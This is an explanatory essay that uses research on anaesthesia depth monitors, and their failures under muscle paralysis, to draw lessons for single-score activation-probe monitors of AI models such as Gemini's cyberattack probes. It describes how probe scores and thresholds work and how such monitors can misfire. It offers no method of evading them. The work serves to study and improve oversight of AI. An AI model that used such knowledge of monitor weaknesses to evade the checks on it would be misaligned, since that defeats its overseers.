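# What Anaesthesia Depth Monitors Teach About Single-Score Monitoring of AI Systems

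## General anaesthesia, awareness, and monitors that report one number

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state of unconsciousness that allows a patient to undergo surgery. Since the 1990s, companies have sold monitors that record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the forehead and convert it into a single number between 0 and 100, called a depth index. Hospitals bought them partly because, in rare cases, patients wake during surgery, cannot move, and remember it afterwards. Developers of AI systems now run similar monitors, which calculate one score from a model's internal activity and raise an alarm when the score passes a set level. Clinicians have tested the anaesthetic monitors for about thirty years, while engineers have tested the AI monitors for only a few, so the anaesthetic research may reveal problems that the AI monitors could share.

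### Why a paralysed patient cannot signal

NICE, the body that advises the English health service on treatments, has evaluated depth monitors. One part of that evaluation, *Clinical need and practice*, lists awareness, pain, recall, distress and movement as the things anaesthetic drugs have to prevent. Anaesthetists usually combine drugs to do this. A hypnotic removes consciousness, an opioid dulls pain, and about half of patients also receive a muscle relaxant. The relaxant causes neuromuscular block, a paralysis that makes it easier to insert a breathing tube and keeps the patient still during surgery, but it does not affect consciousness.

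Patients can get too little hypnotic because people differ in how much they need, because anaesthetists deliberately give less to those whose circulation would not stand a full dose, or because equipment fails or someone forgets to switch it on. Without neuromuscular block, an underdosed patient will often jerk a limb or grimace, and the anaesthetist gives more drug. The block prevents these movements, leaving heart rate, blood pressure, sweating, tears and the pupils as signs. Berger-Estilita, Absalom and Gelb (2026), in *Making brain monitoring routine*, rate these as poor guides to the state of the brain, since painkillers, circulatory drugs and the surgery itself all affect them.

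### How often patients are aware, and what it does to them

In the prevention trials, awareness means being conscious during intended general anaesthesia and remembering it afterwards. Researchers identify it by interviewing patients, and the number of cases they find depends heavily on how they ask. They usually use the Brice interview, in which they briefly ask what the patient last remembers before going to sleep, first remembers on waking, and remembers in between. They often repeat the interview because memories can surface late. In one Swedish study, researchers found six cases at the first interview, seven more at a second interview one to three days after surgery, and another five at a third, a week or two after surgery.

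Studies of this kind have put awareness at 0.1 to 0.2% of anaesthetics for more than a decade. The rate is higher where light anaesthesia is common. The *B AWARE TRIAL* (2004) enrolled only adults at high risk of awareness, and 0.88% of those under routine care were aware, according to the table of incidence studies in Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*.

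A national audit in the UK and Ireland, published in 2014, relied on patients to come forward and got a much lower figure. In *Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, Cook and Pandit counted 141 credible reports against roughly 2.8 million anaesthetics a year, a rate of 1 in 19,600. If the interviews are right, only about one in 40 patients who are aware during anaesthesia reports it. Cook and Pandit suggest that some patients find the episode too trivial to mention and others find it too traumatic, but nobody knows how many fall into each group.

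In the audit, patients reported awareness after 1 in 8,200 anaesthetics with neuromuscular block and 1 in 135,900 without it, a seventeenfold gap. In the interviews, the gap was much smaller. Sebel (2004) cites Swedish rates of 0.18% with block and 0.11% without, based on fewer than twenty cases. A good part of the audit's gap may therefore come from how paralysis changes the experience, rather than from how often patients wake.

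The newest count of awareness cases is lower than the older interview studies would predict. Jhanji, Booth and colleagues (2026), in *Total Intravenous vs Volatile Inhalational Anesthesia for Major Noncardiac Surgery*, randomised 2,508 people aged 50 or over in 49 UK hospitals and asked them on days 3 and 30 about awareness during surgery. They found two certain or probable cases, under 0.1%. Elderly patients were under-represented among the awareness cases in the national audit, so this figure may not apply to younger patients.

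Patients who do remember can be seriously harmed. Pandit, Wang and Andrade, in the audit's chapter on patients' experiences, describe an earlier study of 46 cases in which 46% of patients felt pain, 57% felt helpless and 67% tried to communicate with the staff. In the audit itself, three quarters of the experiences lasted under five minutes, yet about half of the patients were distressed at the time and 41% suffered longer-term effects such as nightmares, flashbacks and fear of further surgery. Estimates of post-traumatic stress disorder range from 0 to 70% across studies, with a pooled rate near 15%; the 70% figure comes from five patients out of seven. Being unable to move seems to cause much of the harm. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, notes that patients recognised pain, whereas total paralysis was new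 to them and felt like entombment.

Patients can experience their surroundings during anaesthesia without remembering it afterwards. This experience, remembered or not, is called connected consciousness. Researchers detect it with the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the muscle relaxant, they inflate a cuff on one arm to keep the drug out of that forearm, and then they ask the patient to squeeze a hand. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, reports a meta-analysis of 22 such studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. This figure probably overstates the rate in routine practice, because many of the studies used deliberately light anaesthesia and their results varied widely. In one 253-patient study that Chen and colleagues list, 4.6% responded, and none of the participants recalled anything from the operation. Even 4.6% is more than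 twenty times the usual rate of awareness.

Researchers disagree about what a squeeze of the hand means. Pandit points out that these patients respond when someone speaks to them but rarely move on their own to alert anyone, and he does not treat the movement as proof of consciousness. *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, a narrative review, found no evidence that unremembered responses cause psychological harm. A monitor could miss most connected consciousness and still look good in a trial that counts only what patients remember.

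### Measuring the dose and measuring the brain

An anaesthetist can measure how much drug the patient is getting, or measure what the drug is doing to the brain.

The dose of an anaesthetic gas such as sevoflurane is easy to measure. A sensor in the breathing circuit reads the end-tidal concentration, which is the concentration of the gas at the end of each exhaled breath. That air comes from deep in the lungs, where it exchanges gas with the blood, so the reading follows the level in the brain with a short lag. Clinicians express it in units of MAC, the minimum alveolar concentration, which is the concentration at which half of patients do not move when cut. One MAC of sevoflurane and one MAC of isoflurane are comparable doses, although the percentages in the breath differ. *Suddenly I notice that I am awake…*, a German case report from 2025, repeats the common advice not to let the gas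 fall below 0.7 MAC.

MAC has its own weaknesses as a guide to consciousness. It is a population median, so a particular patient may need more or less anaesthetic. It is also based on whether patients move in response to incision, and that movement is largely a spinal reflex that can occur with the cortex deeply suppressed. Still, an end-tidal reading shows that the drug is reaching the patient.

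Intravenous anaesthesia, usually a continuous infusion of propofol, has no reliable, routine way to monitor the drug's concentration, which Chen and colleagues call a basic weakness of the method. A pump can display the level that a mathematical model predicts from the infusion so far, but the prediction holds only if the drug is entering a vein. If the tubing has come loose under the surgical drapes, or the needle has slipped into the surrounding tissue, the display may still look normal. Fully intravenous techniques made up 8% of anaesthetics in the UK audit and 18% of its awareness cases. When guidelines do favour brain monitoring, it is often for intravenous anaesthesia combined with neuromuscular block.

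The brain's response shows up in the electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity from the scalp. *Counting the waves* (Schuller and Ly, 2025) explains that the signal comes mainly from the top few millimetres of the cortex and that scalp electrodes also pick up muscle and eye movements. When a person is awake, the waves are small and fast. Propofol and the common anaesthetic gases produce large, slow waves and, at higher doses, burst suppression, in which bursts of activity alternate with periods of almost no activity. This sequence varies between people, and some other drugs, such as ketamine, do not produce it.

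### The depth indices

The most studied depth index is the bispectral index, or BIS. It runs from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100 (awake), and the manufacturer recommends 40 to 60 for surgery. Aspect Medical Systems developed it, Covidien later bought Aspect, and Medtronic then bought Covidien, so the same product appears in studies under three different makers' names. Other companies build it into their equipment under licence, according to NICE's *The technologies*. Its main competitors work similarly.

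| Monitor | Index | Scale | Recommended range for surgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS | Bispectral index | 0–100 | 40–60 |
| Entropy (GE Healthcare) | State Entropy | 0–91 | 40–60 |
| Conox (Fresenius Kabi) | qCON | 0–99 | 40–60 |
| SedLine (Masimo) | Patient State Index | 0–100 | 25–50 |

A fifth device, the Narcotrend from the German firm MT MonitorTechnik, also appears often in the research. The devices' scales look alike but are not interchangeable. A reading of 55 is in range on a BIS monitor but too high on a SedLine.

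Schuller and Ly object to calling any of these indices a measure of anaesthetic depth. They compare two patients with BIS values in the low 20s, one on propofol alone and one on a high dose of sevoflurane. Both are unconscious, but the patient on propofol will still move so much by reflex that surgery is impossible, while the patient on sevoflurane lies still. They also contrast the indices with the pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates blood oxygen from a known physical principle. A depth index has no such principle behind it. Its designers picked features of the EEG and combined them in whatever way best fitted the patients and drugs in their development data.

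Anaesthetists can use the resulting number as an alarm or as a dosing target, and evidence for one use provides little support for the other. When they use it as an alarm, they check the drug supply if the number drifts out of range during an otherwise standard anaesthetic. When they use it as a dosing target, they give less drug when the number is low and more when it is high. Schuller and Ly accept the number as an alarm but not as the main guide to dosing. Berger-Estilita and colleagues want brain monitoring in every general anaesthetic, partly to avoid overdosing, and argue that nobody demanded comparable proof of benefit for the blood pressure cuff. Even they don't want clinicians to rely on the index without looking at the underlying brain waves.

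### The AI counterpart

A language model such as Google's Gemini processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which later layers use to calculate the model's output. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input and outputs a score for one property, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Engineers run texts with and without the property through the model and adjust the probe's weights until its scores separate the two sets. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and averages over the tokens. Its score is $s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w \cdot x_j + b\right)$, where $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$, $w$ is the list of weights, $n$ is the number of tokens, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a function that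 maps any number into the range 0 to 1. The alarm sounds when $s$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this family, most of them more elaborate, that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for cyberattacks. The work informed probes that now run in the public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model already produces, so running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read every request. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by weighing missed attacks against false alarms, and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also tested a version that sends requests with uncertain scores to a language model to check.

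A depth index and an activation probe are both single-score monitors. Each compresses an internal signal with many dimensions to one number, using a formula fitted to labelled examples, and each is meant to detect something rare. Both also depend on people to make the alarm useful, whether an anaesthetist at the bedside or staff at an AI company who review flagged requests or decide beforehand what an alarm will trigger. This parallel is an inference from the two literatures, which developed separately.

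### What makes an alarm good

An invented example can introduce a few terms that apply to both anaesthesia and AI monitors. Suppose that in 10,000 operations 10 patients are awake. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event is present, is 0.1%. A monitor sounds an alarm whenever its number rises above a threshold of 60, and it catches 9 of the 10 awake patients. Its false-alarm rate, the share of cases without the event in which the alarm sounds, is 5%, or about 500 of the 9,990 unconscious patients. The staff therefore hear about 509 alarms, of which 9, or about 1 in 57, are real. In 10,000 operations on a high-risk group with a base rate of 1%, the same monitor catches 90 of 100 awake patients and sounds falsely for 495 others, so about 1 alarm in 6 or 7 is real. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms in either group but miss more awake patients.

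Discrimination is how well the score ranks true cases above the rest, regardless of the threshold. Researchers often summarise it as the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen awake patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen unconscious one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Calibration is whether a given score or threshold means the same thing in every group and setting. Suppose half of the 10,000 patients are elderly and score 8 points higher than younger patients, whether awake or unconscious. The monitor still ranks elderly patients against each other just as well, so its discrimination within that group is unchanged. But a threshold of 60 now flags elderly patients who would have scored 53 if they were younger, and their false-alarm rate might be 15% instead of 5%. An anaesthetist who responds to each of these false alarms with more drug will overdose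 patients who were already unconscious.

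## How the depth indices are calculated: disassembly and replayed recordings

Aspect Medical Systems never published the full formula behind BIS, so for most of the monitor's history anaesthetists knew only roughly how it worked. The standard account, a 1998 primer on EEG processing by Ira Rampil, described four components whose weights changed with the depth of anaesthesia. Under light sedation, the monitor relied on the beta ratio, which compares fast brain waves with medium ones. At the depths needed for surgery, it relied mainly on SynchFastSlow. This measure comes from bispectral analysis, which gives the index its name and tests whether waves of different frequencies keep a fixed timing relative to one another. In very deep anaesthesia, the monitor relied on two measures of burst suppression.

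This account left out the weights, the rule for switching between ingredients, and the formula for one of the suppression measures. Satoshi Hagihira of Osaka University wrote in a 2015 email that only three articles had described the calculation, none in detail and all with errors. He said the developers had left the company, and he thought nobody could now find out the exact algorithm. Jaganjac quotes the email in the mailing-list thread *bispectral index (BIS) plug-in for EEGLAB*.

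### Guessing the formula from the output

Researchers could still compare the monitor's inputs with its outputs. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, did this with about 31 million data points from 5,427 patients at a hospital in Seoul. They plotted how often each BIS value occurred and saw abrupt jumps at 41, 61 and 78. They guessed that the monitor switches equations at these values, and they added a boundary at 21 from earlier work. A machine-learning program then built a decision tree that sorted each moment into one of the five resulting ranges, and a separate equation for each range estimated the BIS value. On patients not used to fit the model, half of its predictions fell within about 4 points of the monitor's value.

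The tree used the electrical power of the forehead muscles to decide whether a patient's score should be above or below 61, roughly the upper limit for surgery. High muscle power alone was enough to put the score above 61, unless the EEG was nearly flat for about half the time or more. This rule turned out to be a good guide to how the monitor itself behaves.

Lee and colleagues' model also relied heavily on the spectral edge frequency, the frequency below which 95% of the EEG's power lies, which is not among the core ratios later found in the monitor's code. It tends to move with those ratios, so it could stand in for them, and the model predicted the monitor's index fairly well while partly using different inputs.

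### Taking the monitor apart

*A Forensic Disassembly of the BIS Monitor* (2020) describes how the anaesthetist Christopher Connor bought a second-hand A-2000, an early BIS monitor, after some key patents had expired. He identified its processors and memory chips and read out the software through debugging connections that the original engineers had left in place. He then traced each number the monitor exports from the output socket back to the code that produced it.

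To check the method, Connor completely decoded two simpler outputs and found a bug in one of them, the spectral edge frequency. A perfectly flat EEG triggers it. *Making processed EEG work in perioperative practice*, a lecture for anaesthetists (Humphreys, 2024), reports that three minutes of flat signal produce an edge frequency of 30 Hz (cycles per second). Awake people usually have an edge of 20 to 25 Hz, so a brain with no detectable activity looks wide awake on this secondary readout.

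In 2021 Connor got the extracted code to run on an ordinary computer. He worked out how the monitor prepares the EEG for its main program, recreated the signal-processing chip in software, and patched the code to run without the rest of the hardware. He tested it on a recording from a 13-year-old in normal sleep, made while a newer BIS monitor was also scoring the child. Sleeping children are convenient test subjects because their BIS values range widely and include values that nominally mean general anaesthesia. Such a reading therefore doesn't establish that someone is anaesthetised. The emulated scores correlated with the newer monitor's at 0.943, about as closely as the company's own software versions correlate with one another.

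The emulator reproduced the scores but did not show how they were calculated. Connor (2022), in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, therefore fed it EEGs from 12 surgical patients, watched which parts of the code ran, and rewrote those parts in a readable programming language. He called this version ibis. Its scores correlated with the original's at r = 0.997 and differed from them by a quarter of a point on average, with a scatter of ±2.6 points.

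He then shortened the program to 64 lines that a reader can follow from beginning to end, which makes it a good explanation of the monitor. This version, openibis, correlated with the original at r = 0.94 and differed by 2.6 points on average, with a scatter of ±12. Twelve points is more than half the width of the recommended range for surgery, so openibis is only a rough substitute for the monitor.

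Connor found that the score does not appear to depend on a bispectral index. Bispectral analysis needs the timing, or phase, of each wave, and Schuller and Ly explain that the software discards this information as soon as it has split the EEG into frequencies. The older account was right about which frequency bands SynchFastSlow compares. The recovered code does compare activity between 40 and 47 Hz with activity across the whole range from 0.5 to 47 Hz, but it uses ordinary power instead of the bispectrum. By 2023, a German review, *Processed EEG for personalized dosing of anesthetics during general anesthesia*, described the bispectral explanation as something people had once assumed.

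### From the electrodes to the number

Schuller and Ly give a simplified version of the recovered calculation. The monitor amplifies the voltage difference between electrodes on the forehead and samples it about 256 times a second. It cuts the recording into overlapping segments of about two seconds and rejects those that look like interference from sources such as eye blinks, movement or the surgeon's electric cautery. Some interference resembles EEG closely enough to get through. A forced-air warmer can shake the monitor's cables and raise the score, and a transformer in the operating table can raise or lower it.

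Next, the monitor uses a Fourier transform to split each remaining segment into waves of different frequencies, and calculates the power at each frequency, which is proportional to the square of the wave's height. It averages the results over the last 30 to 60 seconds and adds up the power within certain bands. It then calculates three main ratios, in which $P_{a-b}$ is the power between $a$ and $b$ Hz.

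| Ratio | Formula | As anaesthesia deepens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta Ratio | $\log(P_{30-47}/P_{11-20})$ | Falls |
| Normalised Gamma | $\log(P_{40-47}/P_{0.5-47})$ | Falls, and responds more once slow waves are large |
| Delta Ratio | $\log(P_{0.5-4}/P_{11-20})$ | Rises |

*Monitoring the Depth of Anaesthesia* (Musizza and Ribaric, 2010) points out that most anaesthetic drugs increase activity between 13 and 30 Hz, which could be misread as arousal. The Beta Ratio helps with this because it divides by the power between 11 and 20 Hz, so an increase there lowers the ratio.

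The monitor then rescales the first two ratios to fit the BIS scale. The rescaled Beta Ratio ranges from about 55 to 104, and Normalised Gamma from about 20 to 105. The monitor uses the Beta Ratio if it is the lower of the two. If Normalised Gamma is lower, the monitor blends them in proportions set by the Delta Ratio, giving Normalised Gamma more weight as slow-wave power increases. Since the rescaled Beta Ratio stops near 55, readings well below that depend mostly on Normalised Gamma. Finally, the monitor compresses the result to fit between 0 and 100.

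Burst suppression can override all of this. The monitor measures what percentage of the last 63 seconds the EEG was nearly flat, a figure called the suppression ratio (SR). When the ratio is between 10 and 50%, it lowers the score slightly, to somewhere between 20 and 40. Above 50%, the band powers no longer matter and the monitor applies a simple rule:

$$\text{BIS} = 50 - \frac{\text{SR}}{2}$$

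Suppose the EEG has been flat for 42 of the last 63 seconds. The suppression ratio is 66.7%. Half of that is 33.3, so BIS is 50 − 33.3 = 16.7, which rounds to 17. A completely flat EEG gives 50 − 50 = 0, the bottom of the scale. In this range, each point of BIS corresponds to about 1.3 seconds of flat signal.

Researchers worked out this part of the formula long before anyone opened the monitor, because a straight line is easy to spot in its readings. Bruhn (2002) gave the main point in the title of a letter, *Burst suppression ratio is the only determinant for BIS values below 30*. In an earlier experiment with ten volunteers on propofol, the line fitted perfectly from 40% suppression upward, a slightly lower starting point than in the A-2000. Below 40%, the average score stayed the same however much suppression there was, so a volunteer's EEG could go from continuous activity to being flat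 for two fifths of the time with little change in BIS. An anaesthetist who watched only the number could miss that the patient was getting more drug than necessary.

The line is somewhat different in newer software. Lee and colleagues, whose monitors ran version 4.1, obtained BIS = 42.1 − 0.42 × SR, which gives 14 in the example instead of 17. The two lines are about four points apart at 50% suppression and meet near 0 when the EEG is completely flat. (Lee and colleagues print the older rule as 50 − SR/20. This must be a misprint, as it would give a flat EEG a score of 45.)

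At this end of the scale, the score's accuracy depends on how well suppression is measured. Published methods count the EEG as suppressed when it stays near zero for a minimum time, but their voltage limits range from 5 to 15 microvolts either side of zero and their minimum times from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, so two methods can produce different ratios from the same recording. *OpenBSR* (Connor, 2025) describes an open algorithm whose results agree with the BIS monitor's. It should be particularly useful for research on older patients, who can reach burst suppression at much lower doses.

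The full program calculates more than ten ratios. It can use features from the previous four minutes to help determine which ratio to use, and segments from up to 20 minutes earlier change its threshold for detecting suppression. Two patients with identical EEGs at a given moment could therefore have different scores.

It is uncertain how far these details apply to the monitors now in hospitals, because the A-2000 is an old model and version 4.1 of the software dates from 2004. The main structure seems to have survived, since Lee and colleagues found the switch to a suppression-only rule at 49.8% in their newer data, along with a strong effect of muscle activity. The manufacturer keeps the current coefficients secret. In a 2020 paper, Connor urged the manufacturer to release the original software, and outside researchers could reasonably ask the same of companies that sell AI monitors.

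### Why forehead muscles affect the score

The Beta Ratio and Normalised Gamma both have low-gamma power, from 30 or 40 up to 47 Hz, in the numerator. In an awake person, most of that power comes from the forehead muscles rather than the brain. These muscles lie directly under the electrodes and are electrically active even at rest. Schuller and Ly attribute more than 90% of the power above 30 Hz to them.

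The muscle signal's effect on the score does little harm in a patient who has had no muscle relaxant, and may even help. Anaesthetics reduce muscle tone as the dose rises, so a fading muscle signal is a reasonable but indirect sign that the drug is working. But a muscle relaxant removes the signal whether or not the patient is conscious. The monitor then calculates a lower score even though the patient's brain has not changed.

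An earlier fit quoted by Lee and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect. For scores between 60 and 100, BIS is about 95 plus 20 times the Beta Ratio, expressed as a base-10 logarithm. If paralysis removes nine tenths of the power above 30 Hz and leaves the 11–20 Hz band unchanged, the Beta Ratio drops by 1 and BIS drops by 20, for example from 95 to 75. The real fall could be larger, because Normalised Gamma also drops and, as Humphreys notes, BIS generally follows the lowest component score. In direct tests, researchers paralysed awake volunteers, and the volunteers' scores fell to low levels.

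The studies used to set the scale could not have corrected for this. Companies matched EEG recordings to how well people responded as they lost consciousness, typically without neuromuscular block. Muscle activity and consciousness disappeared together in those recordings, so a formula that relied on muscle activity would have looked accurate.

Muscle activity can also push the score up. Lee and colleagues show a patient whose BIS jumped above the surgical range when the forehead muscles suddenly became active during surgery. Scores also rose, and varied less, when Connor added random electrical noise to the EEG in his emulator. This makes sense because noise spread evenly across frequencies makes the largest proportional difference in the high bands, where the EEG is weakest.

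BIS monitors display a separate bar for muscle activity, which they calculate from frequencies between 70 and 100 Hz, above the bands that determine the score. A short bar means there is little muscle signal, but it doesn't show how many points the score has lost as a result.

The blog post *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* objects that the algorithm Connor recovered does not appear to use muscle activity deliberately. That may be so, but we can't tell from the code what the designers intended, and Schuller and Ly suspect that the manufacturers do rely on muscle activity. The intention makes no difference to a paralysed patient, because the formula uses all the power in the band regardless of its source.

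### One recording, five monitors

The competing monitors also rely on how power is distributed across frequencies. Entropy measures how evenly the power is spread (up to 32 Hz for State Entropy). Conox combines the power in six bands between 1 and 44 Hz. If their recommended ranges all correspond to the same state, the monitors should agree when they receive the same EEG.

*Five commercial 'depth of anaesthesia' monitors provide discordant clinical recommendations* (2023, co-authored by Schuller) tested this by playing 52 EEG signals recorded during operations into BIS, Entropy, Narcotrend, Conox and SedLine monitors. Each signal included a period when the EEG resembled that of a patient beginning to wake. For each monitor, the researchers checked whether the index stayed inside the manufacturer's recommended range or left it for at least two minutes.

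All five monitors agreed in only 16 of the 52 cases. In 19 cases one monitor disagreed with the other four, and in 17 the split was three to two. In 27 cases at least one monitor indicated that anaesthesia might be too light, and in the other 25 none did. In 16 cases at least one monitor indicated that anaesthesia was too deep, the opposite of what the researchers saw in the EEG. An anaesthetist who followed that monitor would have given less drug to a patient who may already have been getting too little.

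The researchers chose these signals because they showed a difficult period, so the monitors probably agree more often during steady anaesthesia. The researchers judged lightness from the EEG and no one established whether the patients were conscious, so a monitor that stayed in range may sometimes have been right. Still, when only one of two monitors is in range on the same signal, the two ranges can't both mark adequate anaesthesia.

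Schuller and Ly cite studies in which two identical monitors, attached to one patient at the same time, gave readings that differed by more than 10 or 20 points. Entropy monitors have also produced different values when researchers played them the same recording several times. Ten points is half the width of the BIS range for surgery, so the last digit on the screen means very little.

Bench tests like these can show what a monitor calculates and whether its readings are consistent, but not whether patients do better when their anaesthetist uses one. A monitor with inconsistent readings might still be useful as an alarm, and even perfectly consistent readings would do no good if nobody acted on them.

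### How far the number lags behind the brain

A monitor that averages over 30 to 60 seconds cannot respond immediately. The manufacturer gives a processing delay of 5 to 10 seconds for BIS. *Evaluation of Bispectral Index time delay in response to anesthesia induction* (Ferreira, Mendes and colleagues, 2019) mentions an educational video in which the monitor keeps displaying a BIS value for longer than the stated delay after someone cuts through the sensor with scissors.

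Their own estimate came from 45 neurosurgical patients. As each patient went under, they compared the actual BIS with the value that a mathematical model predicted from the drugs infused so far. The actual score lagged by 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds, and the lag was under 10 seconds in only two patients. This method is indirect, so if the model predicts that the drugs reach the brain sooner than they do, the monitor appears slower than it is. An earlier study by the same group, also based on a drug model, estimated the delay at around 120 seconds.

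Replayed recordings allow a more precise measurement of the delay because the researchers know exactly when the signal changes. Ferreira and colleagues describe one such study with artificial EEGs, in which BIS took 14 seconds to follow a switch from awake to anaesthetised and 30 seconds to follow the reverse. Some falls in the index took as long as 66 seconds. A second study by the same researchers used real recordings and found a delay of 25 seconds for a simulated sudden awakening. An average of about half a minute is therefore plausible, although the delay depends on the direction and size of the change.

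With a half-minute delay, a patient could feel an incision before the number changes. Ferreira and colleagues think such a delay is unlikely to cause remembered awareness by itself, since other researchers have suggested that BIS must stay above 60 for at least five minutes before a patient forms a memory. That threshold is doubtful, because most of the experiences reported to the UK and Ireland audit lasted less than five minutes. Ferreira and colleagues advise anaesthetists to watch the monitor's real-time EEG trace as well as the number.

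## Experiments on people known to be conscious

The replayed recordings came from surgical patients whose true state nobody had established. Other researchers avoided this uncertainty by testing the monitors on people who could show they were conscious. Some were volunteers who had received a muscle relaxant but no anaesthetic, and others were surgical patients who squeezed a hand when asked.

### Volunteers paralysed while awake

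In 2003, Messner and colleagues paralysed three members of their own team with suxamethonium, a fast and short-acting muscle relaxant, without giving them any anaesthetic. Their BIS fell from 96 or 97 to lows between 9 and 64, and rose again as the drug wore off. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, a post on an anaesthesia blog, notes that the team kept no record of the raw EEG, so nobody could check what had driven the score down.

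The score of 9 is hard to explain by a loss of high-frequency power alone. Under the rule that Connor recovered from the A-2000, a 9 means the monitor counted the EEG as nearly flat for 82% of the past minute. Waking brain waves are small, and without muscle activity added to them, some may have fallen below the monitor's voltage limit, but this is a guess.

Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers from anaesthesia staff. They used two newer versions of BIS and recorded the raw EEG separately through 22 channels. They gave the volunteers suxamethonium and then rocuronium, a longer-acting muscle relaxant that a second drug can reverse. A cuff kept the relaxants out of one forearm so the volunteers could answer questions with hand signals.

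After the injections, the raw EEG lost the signals from muscles and eye movements but otherwise stayed the same. BIS fell anyway, to as low as 44 on one monitor and 47 on the other, and did not return to its starting level until the volunteers could move again. Some volunteers' scores stayed below 60 for several minutes. The two relaxants had similar effects, and neither version of the monitor was consistently better.

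BIS fell in two steps. It dropped at once to around 80, roughly the fall that the Beta Ratio formula predicts when forehead muscle activity stops. Several minutes later it fell sharply again. The A-2000 can use up to four minutes of past signal to choose between its ratios, which might explain the delay, though that too is a guess.

The volunteers, all anaesthesia professionals, were not drowsy. In a 2024 follow-up paper, which the blog post summarises, they said suxamethonium felt like a heaviness throughout the body and rocuronium felt much like lying comfortably at rest. Anxiety was still common, and one volunteer said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die."

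BIS looks worse judged by its lowest readings than by its typical ones. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports a median of 66 after suxamethonium, with the middle half of values between 60 and 75, and a median of 73 after rocuronium, with the middle half between 66 and 77. An anaesthetist who treated any reading above 60 as an alarm would have been alerted most of the time. But the volunteers had no anaesthetic in their blood. A patient who wakes during surgery usually has some, which also lowers the score, so that patient could easily have a lower reading than a volunteer. Pain from the surgery might raise it. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

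Schuller's team had kept the raw EEG, so they could play it into other companies' monitors. In *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023) replayed each recording 30 times into the GE monitor. State Entropy fell below 60 in nine of ten trials with suxamethonium and eight of nine with rocuronium. The researchers traced most of the variation between replays of the same recording to a cyclical state inside the monitor.

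Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery then tested the Conox in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (2025). Its qCON index fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42% of all qCON values during paralysis were below 60. A second Conox index, which is supposed to reflect the response to painful stimuli, fell below 60 in 11 trials. The replays show that more than one company's formula has this weakness, but they added no new volunteers, so the evidence on all three monitors comes largely from the same ten people.

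### Separating muscle activity from consciousness

Commercial monitors might have this problem because their designers chose poor features. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, checked whether the measures that consciousness researchers use do any better. They reanalysed EEGs that a team at Flinders University in Australia had recorded between 2006 and 2008 from six volunteers in three states:

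- awake and able to move
- awake and paralysed
- paralysed and deeply sedated with propofol.

Researchers usually validate measures of consciousness on people who lose muscle activity and consciousness together, much as companies do when they set the scales of the depth indices. People who are awake but paralysed lose muscle activity while staying conscious. A true measure of consciousness should therefore stay the same when an awake person becomes paralysed, and change when a paralysed person becomes sedated.

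For each measure, Halder and colleagues trained a classifier on five-second stretches of EEG from five volunteers during ordinary wakefulness and sedation, then tested it on the sixth. Several measures distinguished the two states almost perfectly. The researchers then ran the same classifiers on the recordings from awake, paralysed volunteers. A classifier based on Lempel-Ziv complexity, which measures how irregular the signal is, labelled every stretch as unaware. One based on power between 26 and 45 Hz labelled 1% correctly.

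Alpha-band power (8 to 13 Hz) did much better, at 93%. Muscle signals mostly lie above that band. But with six volunteers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 44 to 97%, and Halder and colleagues warn that anaesthetic drugs differ in how they affect alpha waves. They also could not verify that the sedated volunteers were unconscious, because by then the cuff was off and nobody could respond.

Adding recordings of awake paralysis to the training data did not remove the errors. For some measures, then, missing training examples are only part of the problem, because an awake, paralysed brain and a sedated one produce overlapping values that no threshold can separate. Any classifier, including an activation probe, can learn the wrong thing when it is fitted to examples in which two things always occur together.

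### How much this matters once a patient is anaesthetised

The 2015 experiment led to an exchange in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, including a letter by Short, Campbell and Leslie (2016), *Response of bispectral index to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, and a *Reply from the authors* by Newell, Barry and colleagues (2016). Later work offers some reassurance about patients who are already unconscious. Jin, Baik and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, studied 40 patients and found that the effect of paralysis on BIS depended on how conscious they were, with no effect during general anaesthesia. *Part 2* of the blog cites two studies of another relaxant, mivacurium, that found much the same in people whose BIS was already between 40 and 50.

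These findings are compatible with the volunteer experiments. Paralysis barely changes an anaesthetised patient's score because the patient has little muscle activity left to lose. An awake patient has much more, so paralysis can change the score substantially in the patients the alarm is meant to detect. A company that tested for this effect only in anaesthetised patients would probably miss it.

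The blog also argues that BIS must distinguish awake from unconscious patients to some extent, because BIS monitoring reduced awareness in several trials that allowed muscle relaxants. It suggests a new trial with deep paralysis throughout anaesthesia, which is now practical because anaesthetists can reverse even a profound rocuronium block. That would be a fairer test of the alarm than using volunteers who have had no anaesthetic.

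### Patients who squeeze a hand

The isolated forearm technique allows a similar check during real surgery. But the cuff cuts off the arm's blood supply, so Halder and colleagues put the technique's useful time at about 20 minutes. A conscious patient whose arm is too weak to squeeze will also look unconscious.

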